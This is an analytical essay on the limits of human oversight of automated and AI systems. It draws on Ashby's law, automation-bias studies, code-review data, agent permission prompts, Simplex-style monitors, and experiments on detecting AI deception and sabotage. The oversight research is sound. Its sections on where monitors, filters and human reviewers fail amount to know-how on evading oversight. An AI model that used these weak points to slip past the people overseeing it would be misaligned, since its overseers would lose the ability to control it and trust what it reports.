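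Automation can reduce an operator's response variety by leaving some responses unpractised. Suppose a control room faces 20 kinds of fault, and its operator knows a different correct response to each, a variety of 4.3 bits. New software then handles the 16 most common kinds. The operator now normally needs only four responses, or 2 bits, but may face any of the 20 faults if the software breaks down. If the operator by then remembers only eight of the responses, Ashby's law gives a minimum of three different outcomes without buffering (20 divided by 8, rounded up). A fully practised operator could have held the outcome constant.

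When operators lose the ability to respond to some failures, the loss may go unnoticed until the software fails, because they don't use those responses while it works. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the most spending on operator training.

She was also concerned that an operator who takes over suddenly has to work out what the process is doing during the emergency, while one who has run it by hand for an hour already has a detailed picture. The Knight engineers were in a similar position, since they first had to discover which part of the system was producing the trades.

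Later evidence supports Bainbridge in part. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a flight simulator. Despite long use of automation, the pilots could still mostly scan instruments and handle the controls well. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

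Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences in patients or workload may account for some of the decline. If the AI was the cause, the doctors' unaided skill weakened within a few months.

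Bainbridge's argument doesn't imply that automation should always replace the person. The post on Ashby's law and software points out that automatic controllers fail in states their designers never imagined, while engineers can revise their understanding of a system and eventually repair it. This ability helps if the system's behavior stays tolerable long enough for them to work out what is wrong. Engineers have enough time when a web page loads slowly for an hour, but they didn't when Knight's router malfunctioned.

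### Watching for rare errors

Much oversight consists of waiting for something that rarely happens. During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in their watches. He had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in equal steps and press a key whenever it made a double jump. In a two-hour session, they missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour.

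People who are actively searching also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in pictures of overlapping objects, much as an airport screener looks through luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in 100 did.

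People did worse when targets were rarer, which Ashby's law cannot explain. By his measure, rarer targets should be easier to deal with because they involve less uncertainty. A target present half the time has an entropy of 1 bit per picture, while one present 1% of the time has only 0.08 bits. Human capacity depends partly on what people have come to expect. If refund software errs once in 100 decisions, its reviewer may miss errors that would be obvious if errors were common.

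Automation bias can make people worse at tasks they do well alone. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) gave 80 students a simulated flying task, with or without a computerised aid that told them when something needed attention. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it missed the event about 41% of the time, compared with about 3% for students without it. When the aid recommended an action that the instruments contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time. The students could see accurate instruments throughout, so they had the information they needed and could have responded correctly.

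A randomised trial in Pakistan found that flawed advice from a language model lowered doctors' scores for diagnostic reasoning. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues asked 44 doctors to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Half received correct advice from ChatGPT on every case, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. Scores averaged 84.9% with the correct advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

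The trial shows that training didn't protect the doctors from bad advice. It doesn't show how much the bad advice lowered their scores, because both groups received advice. Some of the difference between the groups may have come from the right advice raising one group's scores. The written cases also lacked much that doctors have in practice, such as a patient to question and colleagues to consult.

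Automation bias reduces an overseer's effective variety, but this description doesn't explain why the bias occurs. Its causes may include trust in software that is usually right, a wish to save effort, or an employer that rewards speed.

### When the law requires an overseer

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and found that many relied on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes or to decide when to depart from its advice. Research suggested that people generally could not do this well. Green argued that the policies therefore failed to protect the public and also helped to legitimise faulty algorithms, because an agency could point to its human overseer instead of showing that the algorithm was fit for use.

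This could happen in the refund example. The software makes six errors an hour and the reviewer finds about one, which leaves five. If human clerks would have made only, say, three errors an hour, customers would have been better off with the clerks. The shop might still adopt the software because the reviewer makes it seem safe. Anyone harmed by an error may then blame the reviewer, who had little chance of finding it.

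Green proposed shifting the burden of proof to agencies. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and evidence before the agency could proceed.

One reply is that poor oversight calls for better institutions around the overseer. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Johann Laux (2023) argues that rule-makers should assume overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives, and guard against this, for instance by requiring overseers to justify their decisions and by having people decide collectively. His argument is compatible with much of Green's proposal, since Laux and Green both want organisations to do more than appoint somebody to watch.

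Green's objection is weaker against a rule that also sets other requirements. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, for example, belongs to a set of duties that also covers risk management and accuracy. Those duties may not suit software that changes its behaviour as it works. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, and that its intermittent monitoring gives regulators few ways to intervene in what an agent does.

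The evidence also doesn't imply that removing the reviewer would help. If the shop is already committed to the software, a reviewer who finds one error in six is better than none, unless someone relies on the reviewer to find the other five.

### Reviewing code written by AI

Software companies provide some of the best current evidence on human review, because they record who approved each change. Programmers usually submit a change as a *pull request*, which colleagues can examine before somebody merges it into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one unnamed company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output, which he measured in merged pull requests.

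By April 2026, each active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. The total volume had risen to 3.1 times its earlier level but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. Review changed as follows:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
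| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly. In the week or two after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. This could mean that review remained adequate. Automated reviewers may have caught the simple mistakes, leaving people free to concentrate on the difficult ones. A person who approved a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong. The share of pull requests with a written human comment fell, but their number rose by about two-thirds because the total volume had tripled.

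By the same arithmetic, the number of changes that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. Reverts are a weak test of whether this was safe. Somebody has to notice a defect before reversing the change that caused it, so less scrutiny could lower both code quality and the number of reverts. The merge rate is also a weak test, because a lenient reviewer merges more. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. They interpret the results as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but say they cannot rule out some loss of quality.

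The figures therefore show that human review became thinner, but not whether it became inadequate. The company could find out by having experienced engineers closely examine a random sample of the changes that were approved without comment.

Reviewers could also probably have done more. The typical reviewer commented on only about three pull requests a month both before and after the change, while silent approvals roughly doubled. The company had set a target for merged changes but none for the depth of review, so the incentive to approve may explain the rise in silent approvals as much as the shortage of reviewers does. AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review.

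The evidence from public software projects is also mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for those with signs of AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for much of it. The review rate for "fleet operators", whose name implies that they run many agents at once, fell below 30%. It was only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI isn't the only reason that other people rarely check fleet operators' work.

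*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by people and AI closed without explicit review. Jointly written changes from contributors with little responsibility for the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, the reverse of the pattern for changes written by people alone. When AI-generated code is reviewed, it may take more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

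### Approving an agent's actions

Coding agents can also ask for permission before they run a command or edit a file. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of such requests. A yes-or-no answer that is "yes" 93% of the time carries at most 0.37 bits of information, compared with 1 bit if both answers were equally likely.

The approval rate alone can't show whether people were paying attention. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect overseer would approve 99.9% of requests, but so would a careless one who approved every dangerous request and refused an equal number of harmless ones. The relevant measure is the share of dangerous requests that people approve, which can't be calculated from the overall approval rate. Anthropic thought the constant prompts led people to stop paying close attention to what they were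 approving.

Experienced users of Claude Code seem to have moved from approving each action to monitoring what the agent does. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

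Monitoring becomes harder when many agents work together. If a group of agents exchanged 70,000 messages, one person would need over 580 hours to check them at 30 seconds each.

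## Reducing the variety that reaches the overseer

If an overseer has too much to check, an organisation can restrict the system so that some disturbances no longer happen. It can also filter what the overseer sees, in which case some disturbances still happen but go unnoticed. People often call both simplification. *Simplexity*, a framework for managing complex systems, puts "eliminating items" and "filtering noise" in the same list of methods.

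Restriction and filtering have very different effects in the refund shop. If the shop blocks all payments above £50, the software can't wrongly pay anyone £80. If the shop instead hides payments under £50 from the reviewer, the software makes as many small mistakes as before and nobody checks them. In Ashby's table, restriction deletes rows, while filtering keeps every row but gives the regulator less information about which one has occurred.

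### Restricting what the system can do

The simplest restriction is a permission limit. An AI agent that has ten tools and uses one at each of five steps can produce 100,000 different sequences, or 16.6 bits of variety. With four tools, it can produce only 1,024, or 10 bits. The agent's internal workings are just as complicated, but its overseer has far fewer kinds of behaviour to prepare for.

An interlock prevents two conditions from occurring together. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a lift that can't move while its doors are open. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, is a well-known case of missing interlocks. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had hardware that blocked the beam when the settings were unsafe. The Therac-25 relied on software instead, and it gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and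 1987. In an investigation published in 1993, Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reported that the Therac-20's software contained one of the same errors, which only blew fuses on that machine.

Standard interfaces limit how parts of a system can communicate. If each pair among ten programs exchanges data in its own format, somebody may have to understand 45 formats. With a shared standard, they would need to understand only one. The refund software might accept only an order number, an amount and one of 12 reasons. Without a free-text box, customers couldn't slip in instructions to the software, but they also couldn't explain an unusual problem.

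A rate limit doesn't prevent any kind of error, but it limits how many errors can happen before somebody responds. Limited to ten trades a second, Knight Capital's faulty router would have made 27,000 trades in 45 minutes instead of 4 million. The same limit would also have delayed legitimate orders whenever customers wanted to trade faster than that.

In a staged release, new software handles a few cases before it handles the rest. If the shop starts by giving new refund software 1% of its claims, the software makes six decisions an hour, and the reviewer can check them all in three minutes. Rare faults may not appear at this scale, since a fault that affects one claim in 10,000 would turn up about once in 70 days, even if the shop worked day and night. The new software also has to handle real cases at each stage. Knight installed its new code on a few servers at a time, but this gave little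 protection because the orders the code was meant for reached all eight servers on the same morning.

Leveson, a safety engineer, has made the general case for this kind of restraint. The strength and cost of materials discourage a bridge designer from adding needless complications, but a programmer can add a function to software at little cost. Designers can therefore build systems with more interactions than anyone can anticipate or guard against. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson argued that human intellect, rather than materials, now limits what people can safely build, so designers must impose their own discipline to keep systems intellectually manageable.

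Her argument goes beyond Ashby's law, which concerns disturbances and places no limit on internal complexity. Interactions that nobody understands can themselves become disturbances, and the overseer won't have prepared responses to them. But intellectual manageability has no agreed measure, so the argument supports simpler designs in general without showing that a particular system is too complex.

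### Letting a simple controller take over

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio to recover. According to Hobbs and colleagues, an automatic system called Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The US Air Force Research Laboratory, in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, in *Auto GCAS*, puts the totals at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots.

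Auto GCAS is an example of *run-time assurance*, which checks a system's behaviour while it operates and overrides unsafe commands. A common form is the *Simplex architecture*, in which a complex controller that nobody has fully verified normally runs the system. A monitor switches to a simple, verified controller when it detects danger. The complex controller can be a person, as in the F-16, or a neural network.

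The computer scientist Lui Sha illustrated the idea in 2001 with two programs for sorting a list, a fast one that might contain errors and a slow one that engineers had proved correct. The fast program sorts the list first and passes the result to the slow one. If the list is already in order, the slow program needs only one quick pass to confirm it. If not, the slow program finishes sorting it. This works if the fast program has only rearranged the items, without losing or altering any. Crenshaw (2008) describes the result as combining the safety of one algorithm with the features of the other.

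The monitor has to act before the system breaks a safety rule, while the simple controller can still prevent it. Suppose a self-driving car is 25 metres from a wall and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its braking rate, so it can stop in time only if

speed ≤ √(2 × 8 × 25) = 20 metres per second.

At 22 metres per second the car needs about 30 metres to stop, so a crash is inevitable even though the car hasn't hit anything yet. The monitor must therefore brake before the car exceeds the limit, with some margin for delays.

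This check is the same however complicated the driving software is. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety mechanism doesn't become harder to verify as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers needn't repeat the verification when they change the controller. This answers the claim that an overseer must be as complex as the system, at least where a simple rule separates safe states from unsafe ones.

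The guarantee holds only if the model behind it is accurate. If the road is icy and the car can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, it needs 100 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, and the monitor will act far too late. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that a learned controller should keep its authority only while the assumptions that make it safe still hold. The monitor would then have to check the road surface as well as the speed.

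Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested the design with neural networks that controlled a small rover and a pendulum that had to stay upright. In both cases, switching to the simple controller prevented failures that the network would have caused. The monitor and simple controller ran in an isolated part of the computer, so that a crash or cyberattack affecting the network's software would not disable them.

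A backup may also fail if it shares faults with the main controller. *GURU* (2026) reports that in nuclear plants the main concern of this kind is a software fault that appears in every identical copy, and that the established defence is to use different designs. But according to Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a simple, reliable core matters most, because dividing effort among several versions can make a system either more or less reliable.

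Operators also have to tolerate the monitor. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions below doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot thought a single unnecessary climb would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. To find out when a recovery would feel premature, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The designers then set Auto GCAS to act less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

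Simplex is harder to apply where nobody can measure how close a system is to danger. The refund shop can check whether a payment exceeds £50, but it has no simple formula for deciding whether a customer deserves the money. *GURU* extends the design to groups of AI agents, with a rules engine as the monitor and validated engineering software as the fallback. This approach suits engineering calculations better than refund claims, because there may be no validated program for judging refund claims.

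### Why a stop button can be enough

A stop button relies on buffering, the K in Ashby's formula. Suppose refund software has 1,000 possible faults, and switching it off always has the same acceptable outcome, in which claims wait until staff can deal with them. K is then log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, and one response is enough for all of the faults. The overseer still has to notice in time that something is wrong.

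American stock exchanges use a similar response. Trading halts when the S&P 500 share index falls by set amounts, whatever caused the fall.

The button fails if stopping is itself harmful. A parked car is usually safe, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air. Engineers must then find some other state in which the system can safely remain:

| System | Likely result of simply stopping | Possible fallback |
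|---|---|---|
| Refund software | Claims wait | Staff decide the claims |
| Car or hovering drone | The vehicle comes to rest | Stop or land in a safe place |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | The aircraft loses lift | Fly in a safe circle |
| Spacecraft near another spacecraft | The spacecraft may drift into a collision | Enter a safe orbit |
| Ventilator in intensive care | The patient may be unable to breathe | Staff ventilate the patient by hand |

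The aircraft, car and spacecraft fallbacks come from Hobbs and colleagues. Circling gives an aircraft's crew more time, but only until the fuel runs low. A nurse who ventilates a patient by hand has to adjust to that patient's breathing, so switching off the ventilator transfers the regulation to the nurse.

Whether stopping is safe may also depend on when it happens. If the refund software stops between recording a payment and sending it, the customer's account will show money that never arrived. The shop can reduce this risk by making the software finish or cancel the current payment before it stops.

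### Filtering what the overseer sees

A filter can group items, apply a threshold or select a sample. Grouping might combine 40 alarms from one broken pump into a single message. Grouping is safe if every alarm in the group calls for the same response, but not if one of them signals a fire. A threshold might show the reviewer only payments above £30, which hides all errors in smaller payments, however many there are.

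Random sampling is a poor way to catch rare errors but a good way to measure how common they are. If the reviewer checks 60 of the 600 hourly decisions at random, the sample misses all six errors about 53% of the time. But over a 40-hour week, the reviewer will check 2,400 decisions and find about 24 errors, enough to estimate that the software's error rate is roughly between 0.6% and 1.4%.

Suppose the shop buys a filter that flags 60 decisions an hour, including 80% of the errors. Checking the flagged decisions takes the reviewer 30 minutes. On average they contain 4.8 of the six errors, and the other 1.2 go unseen. The table compares this with other ways to use the reviewer's time, assuming that the reviewer recognises every error in the decisions checked:

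| Decisions checked each hour | Reviewer's time | Errors found | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 at random | 30 minutes | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| 120 at random | 60 minutes | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| 60 flagged | 30 minutes | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| 60 flagged and 60 others at random | 60 minutes | 4.9 | 1.1 |

Eight percent of the flagged decisions are wrong, compared with 1% of all decisions, so the filter makes the reviewer eight times as effective in the same half hour. It may also help the reviewer stay alert, because people miss fewer errors when errors are more common.

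Each hour, 1.2 unseen errors still reach customers, which adds up to 48 in a 40-hour week. These errors may also be concentrated among certain customers. For example, if the filter can't read handwritten receipts, most of the errors may affect customers who submit those receipts. A reviewer who looks only at flagged decisions couldn't discover this.

The random check in the last row of the table is useful because it would show the shop if the filter were failing, which the flagged decisions alone might not. Checking another 60 decisions at random finds only one extra error every seven or eight hours, or about five a week. If the filter deteriorated and caught only half the errors, the same check would find about 13 a week.

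### Alarm rationalisation

Industrial plants filter information for their operators through *alarm rationalisation*. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) Safety Centre, describes how a team reviews each alarm against written principles, decides whether to keep it and records the reason. In *Why is alarm management an issue?*, the Health and Safety Executive says every alarm should have a defined response and give operators enough time to carry it out. By this standard, a normal event such as "pump stopped" is not an alarm (IChemE, 2021).

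A full review takes a lot of work, so the IChemE Safety Centre suggests that existing plants may start with "bad actors", alarms that repeat often and needlessly. Engineers can stop an alarm from switching rapidly on and off by adding a short delay. Operators can "shelve" a nuisance alarm, which hides it for a limited time.

The guidance sets a target of about one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation, because an operator needs roughly that long to assess a problem, act and see the result. During an upset, the target is no more than ten alarms in ten minutes. The operators at Milford Haven received alarms at 25 times that rate. About 80% of alarms should have low priority and only 5% high priority, so that the urgent ones stand out.

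A plant can meet these targets by deleting alarms that operators need. *Quality vs. quantity of alarm messages* notes that most standards measure how many alarms operators receive, and few address how operators respond. A filter can also make an alarm less intrusive without hiding it. *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* describes an intensive care unit that silenced the alarms for premature heartbeats but still showed them on the monitor.

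McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, measured alarms before and after such changes at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. Most of the alarms were low-priority warnings that a baby's blood oxygen had left the target range of 90% to 95%. In an hour of observation, 131 of these alarms stopped by themselves, and staff had needed to act on only three of them.

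The team widened the alarm limits to 86% and 97%, doubled the delay before an alarm sounded to 20 seconds and tried a new sensor. Alarms that stopped by themselves fell from 14 to 5 per patient per hour. Babies spent 50% of their time in the target range both before and after, so the team found no sign that the changes had harmed the babies.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. Wider limits and longer delays were bound to reduce the number of alarms. The average time in range would barely change if staff responded too late to one rare emergency, although the monitors also had a separate high-priority alarm for oxygen below 80%. The study had no control group. In later checks the alarm rate stayed at about 6, but McCauley and colleagues didn't report the time in range again. Before the changes, 37% of staff said they had seen alarm fatigue delay an urgent response, compared with 34%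 afterwards, which was not a significant difference.

Results elsewhere are also mixed. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service*, found that new default settings and staff training were not enough to reduce alarm fatigue in another intensive care unit. The review *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* found only limited direct evidence that alarm management improves patient safety or reduces mental workload. Hospitals can reduce the number of alarms, but they have less evidence that staff then respond better to the important ones.

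### Finding a constraint

An overseer's task may be easier than it looks, even if nobody changes the system. Ashby wrote that discovering a constraint may turn "regulation impossible" into "regulation possible". This discovery is "the would-be regulator's only hope" if the regulator's capacity is hard to increase and the other remedies aren't available.

If the reviewer finds that all six errors an hour occur among the 20 claims with receipts in a foreign currency, they can check those 20 in ten minutes and catch every error. The software hasn't changed, and the errors always had less variety than the shop assumed.

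Every filter that does better than random sampling relies on a constraint of this kind, because the errors must have something in common for the filter to detect. But the constraint may stop holding. Suppose an update fixes the currency problem but causes new errors in claims for gift cards. The reviewer keeps checking the 20 foreign claims, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the software has improved. People can also break a constraint deliberately. If fraudsters learn that nobody checks claims below £30, they will start making claims for £29.

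A constraint that a mechanism enforces is therefore more dependable than one that somebody has only observed. The shop might observe that the software has never paid more than £50, but a new kind of claim could change that. If the payment system rejects anything above £50, the limit will hold as long as that mechanism works. Where the shop can only observe a constraint, it needs to keep checking that it still holds, for example by sampling claims outside the group where it expects errors.

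### When reduction is necessary, and what it costs

If an overseer's capacity is fixed and too small, and the organisation can't accept worse outcomes or add buffering, it has to reduce the disturbances or find that they have less variety than it thought. If the reviewer is the only person available and the shop can tolerate just one wrong refund an hour, even the filter is not quite enough, so the shop would have to restrict the software or find a better way to predict its errors.

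Restriction is also necessary where harm is irreversible or happens faster than a person can respond. People can still set the limits beforehand, or design an automatic response such as the one that saved the F-16.

Filters are particularly weak when nobody can list the possible disturbances, because a filter's designers have to know what to look for. A permission limit can work without such a list. If an agent can read files but not change them, no fault in the agent can delete a file, provided the limit holds. For the same reason, a list of permitted actions protects better against surprises than a list of forbidden ones, which leaves out any action its designers didn't foresee.

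Restricting an automated system reduces what it can do. If 5% of the shop's claims are for more than £50, a £50 limit means somebody else has to settle 30 claims an hour. The reviewer could settle them in 15 minutes at the usual rate, on top of the 30 minutes spent on flagged decisions, but customers with large claims would wait longer.

A cautious limit also reduces performance when there is no danger. If engineers set the car's monitor for icy roads, the car's top speed 25 metres from the wall falls from 20 to 10 metres per second, even on a dry day. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) treats this loss as one of four criteria for comparing safety designs, along with the strength of the guarantee, the amount of computation and the effort of certification. Auto GCAS lets pilots choose a mode for low flying that has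 smaller safety margins but gives less protection.

Run-time assurance also adds parts that can fail and that attackers can target. Hobbs and colleagues therefore advise designers to ask first whether a simple controller could meet the requirements alone. If it can, they need neither the complex controller nor the mechanism that guards against it.

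## Strengthening the overseer with people and tools

If a shop can't restrict its refund software any further without refusing honest customers, it has to give its reviewer more capacity. Ashby described two ways to do this. Several people can work as a team, or one person can set up a machine that does most of the regulating.

### The team as regulator

In his 1958 paper on requisite variety, Ashby reasoned that a team of n people may have up to n times one person's capacity, but only if it is well organised. He gave the example of a chess club that plays against a champion and chooses each move by majority vote. If forty members all spend ten minutes on the same three obvious moves, the club has repeated the same analysis forty times. It could explore far more of the game by giving each member a different line of play, but somebody would have to combine the results.

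A team that looks for errors faces a similar choice. Suppose three reviewers read the same refund decisions, and each independently notices half of the wrong ones. If the shop reopens a case only when at least two of them object, the team catches half the errors, no more than one reviewer would alone. If one objection is enough, the team catches 87.5%, but it also raises more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 2% of the correct decisions, the shop reopens 5.9% of them, compared with about 0.1% under the majority rule.

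Pooling objections works best when people notice different things, as reviewers of scientific papers seem to do. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which drew on 45 expert scientists, found that only 3.4% of the specific criticisms from pairs of human reviewers overlapped.

Voting can still help when the team has to settle on one answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports that individuals answered 43.5% of a varied set of questions correctly, while the majority answer among about three people was correct for 49.9%. If every question had offered only two answers, voting would have lowered accuracy to about 40%. Voting probably helped because the questions had many possible wrong answers, and people who were wrong didn't all choose the same one. On questions about sabotage by AI agents, the majority did slightly worse than individuals.

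How much reviewers need to coordinate depends on whether the cases are independent. Five reviewers who each take a fifth of the shop's 600 hourly decisions can check them all without talking to each other. Ashby called such a task *reducible*, because it splits into parts that don't affect one another. But if a fraudster files ten false claims under ten names, each reviewer may see only two, and neither looks odd by itself. The reviewers may then miss the fraud unless they compare cases.

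To spot the pattern, the reviewers have to share what they see. If each one reads a five-second summary of every claim the others check, a team of five can check only 360 claims an hour. Checking all 600 takes 25 reviewers. No team, however large, could check more than 720 an hour, because reading that many summaries would take the whole hour.

### Amplifying selection

The shop could avoid most of this reading with a program that searches the claims for shared addresses. Ashby ended his book on cybernetics with this kind of arrangement, which he called amplification. An amplifier takes in a little of something and gives out a lot, but the extra has to come from another source. A crane driver moves a lever while an engine lifts the load. Ashby thought his law restricts regulators much as the conservation of energy restricts cranes. Nobody can magnify a regulator's capacity directly, but a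 regulator can draw on another source.

A person can amplify *selection*, the act of picking the right item from a set. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) imagined a man deciding which of two plumbers to telephone, a selection of 1 bit. His secretary then finds that plumber's number among the 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits.

Ashby argued that a machine can do more selecting than its designer, even though it selects only what it was built to select. He answered the objection that this is impossible by saying that medieval engineers could have argued in the same way that no machine would ever amplify a man's strength. A stoker now keeps a whole factory running by shovelling coal, because the burning coal supplies the power. Similarly, a gardener only has to choose a sieve, and the sieve then separates the stones from the soil.

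Ashby also quantified the gain. A water bath that needs 100 corrections a day, each a choice between heating and cooling, needs 36,500 bits of selection a year. If a thermostat can be built with 1,000 bits of selection, it multiplies that effort about 36 times over the year. In another example, twenty men can't keep 2,000 rooms at a constant temperature and humidity by adjusting the controls themselves. They may succeed as mechanics who maintain air conditioners, because each conditioner gets its information directly from the room and the mechanics don't have to handle it.

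The people in these examples still have to choose the goal, make sure the machine receives the right information, and repair it when it fails. Choosing the goal can be the hardest part. Ashby imagined a machine that searches for a way to organise society that keeps unemployment below 100,000, violent crimes below 10 a week and every family's income above £500 a year. A government could meet the second condition by locking up everyone it suspected might become violent, and nothing in the three conditions would rule that out.

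### Checkers, tests and AI critics

Modern oversight tools amplify selection in the same way. They differ in what the overseer has to choose and in where the rest of the selection comes from:

| Tool | What a person chooses | What supplies the rest | What the tool can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | Rules, such as one refund per order | The shop's records and the computer's speed | Errors that no rule covers |
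| Test suite | Test cases and the correct results | A computer that reruns every test after each change | Faults that the cases don't trigger |
| Anomaly detector | Past data and a threshold | The patterns in that data | Errors common enough to look normal |
| AI critic | Instructions and the material to examine | What the model learned in training | Faults that it never learned to recognise |

A test suite resembles the machine Ashby had in mind, which rejects one state after another until it reaches one that meets its designer's conditions. A programmer who writes 200 tests and runs them after every change gets 200,000 checks over 1,000 changes. Ashby's essay also helps explain what such tests leave out. A system with 1,000 settings, each with 100 possible values, has 10²⁰⁰⁰ combinations, which is too many to test. If the settings work independently, 100,000 tests are enough, and they take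 a little over a day at one per second. Programmers who test each part separately are relying on that independence, and will miss faults that arise only when parts interact.

Running tests also doesn't help if none of them can reveal the fault. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people who supervised AI agents writing code. They had the tools to find the defects, and they ran tests and inspected outputs, but they never chose the check that would have exposed a silent defect. They also sometimes misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found defects much more often on some tasks than on others.

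AI critics can suggest checks a person wouldn't think of. AAAI, a large AI conference, tried AI-written reviews of papers submitted to its 2026 meeting. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), survey respondents preferred them to human reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The organisers also planted errors in published papers, and their system found more of them than a language model did by itself. However, the AI reviews misread some equations and tables, ran too long and often failed to separate serious problems from trivial ones. An overseer who receives 30 unranked criticisms has to sort them, which uses up some of the capacity the critic was meant to add.

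### Experiments on AI-assisted oversight

Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for ways to supervise AI systems that may outperform their supervisors. In an early experiment, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let people chat with an unreliable AI assistant while answering questions. They did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they had done without it.

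*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports a more recent experiment with a much smaller gain. It compared more than 420 people, none of them chosen for expertise, with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions that tested specialist knowledge, fact-checking, understanding long documents and detecting deception. On 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time, 19 percentage points more often than the majority of the people. The best rule for choosing between the human answer and the model's reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points that the study was far too small to distinguish from chance.

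On 8.9% of the questions, people were right and the model was wrong, so a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have reached about 78%. But the model's confidence was a poor guide to when it was wrong, and no better than chance on the deception questions. On the low-confidence questions described earlier, people scored 28.4% alone and 38.3% after seeing the model's two most likely answers, while the model scored 37.7% alone.

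The experiment also tested splitting questions into smaller parts and giving people only the parts the model was unsure about. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and 10 points on fact-checking, but didn't change on deception and fell by 42 points on advanced science. Each figure rests on a small number of questions. In one deception question, which asked whether an AI system was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, the model broke the question into smaller ones about gardening, so people carefully answered questions that had nothing to do with the suspicion.

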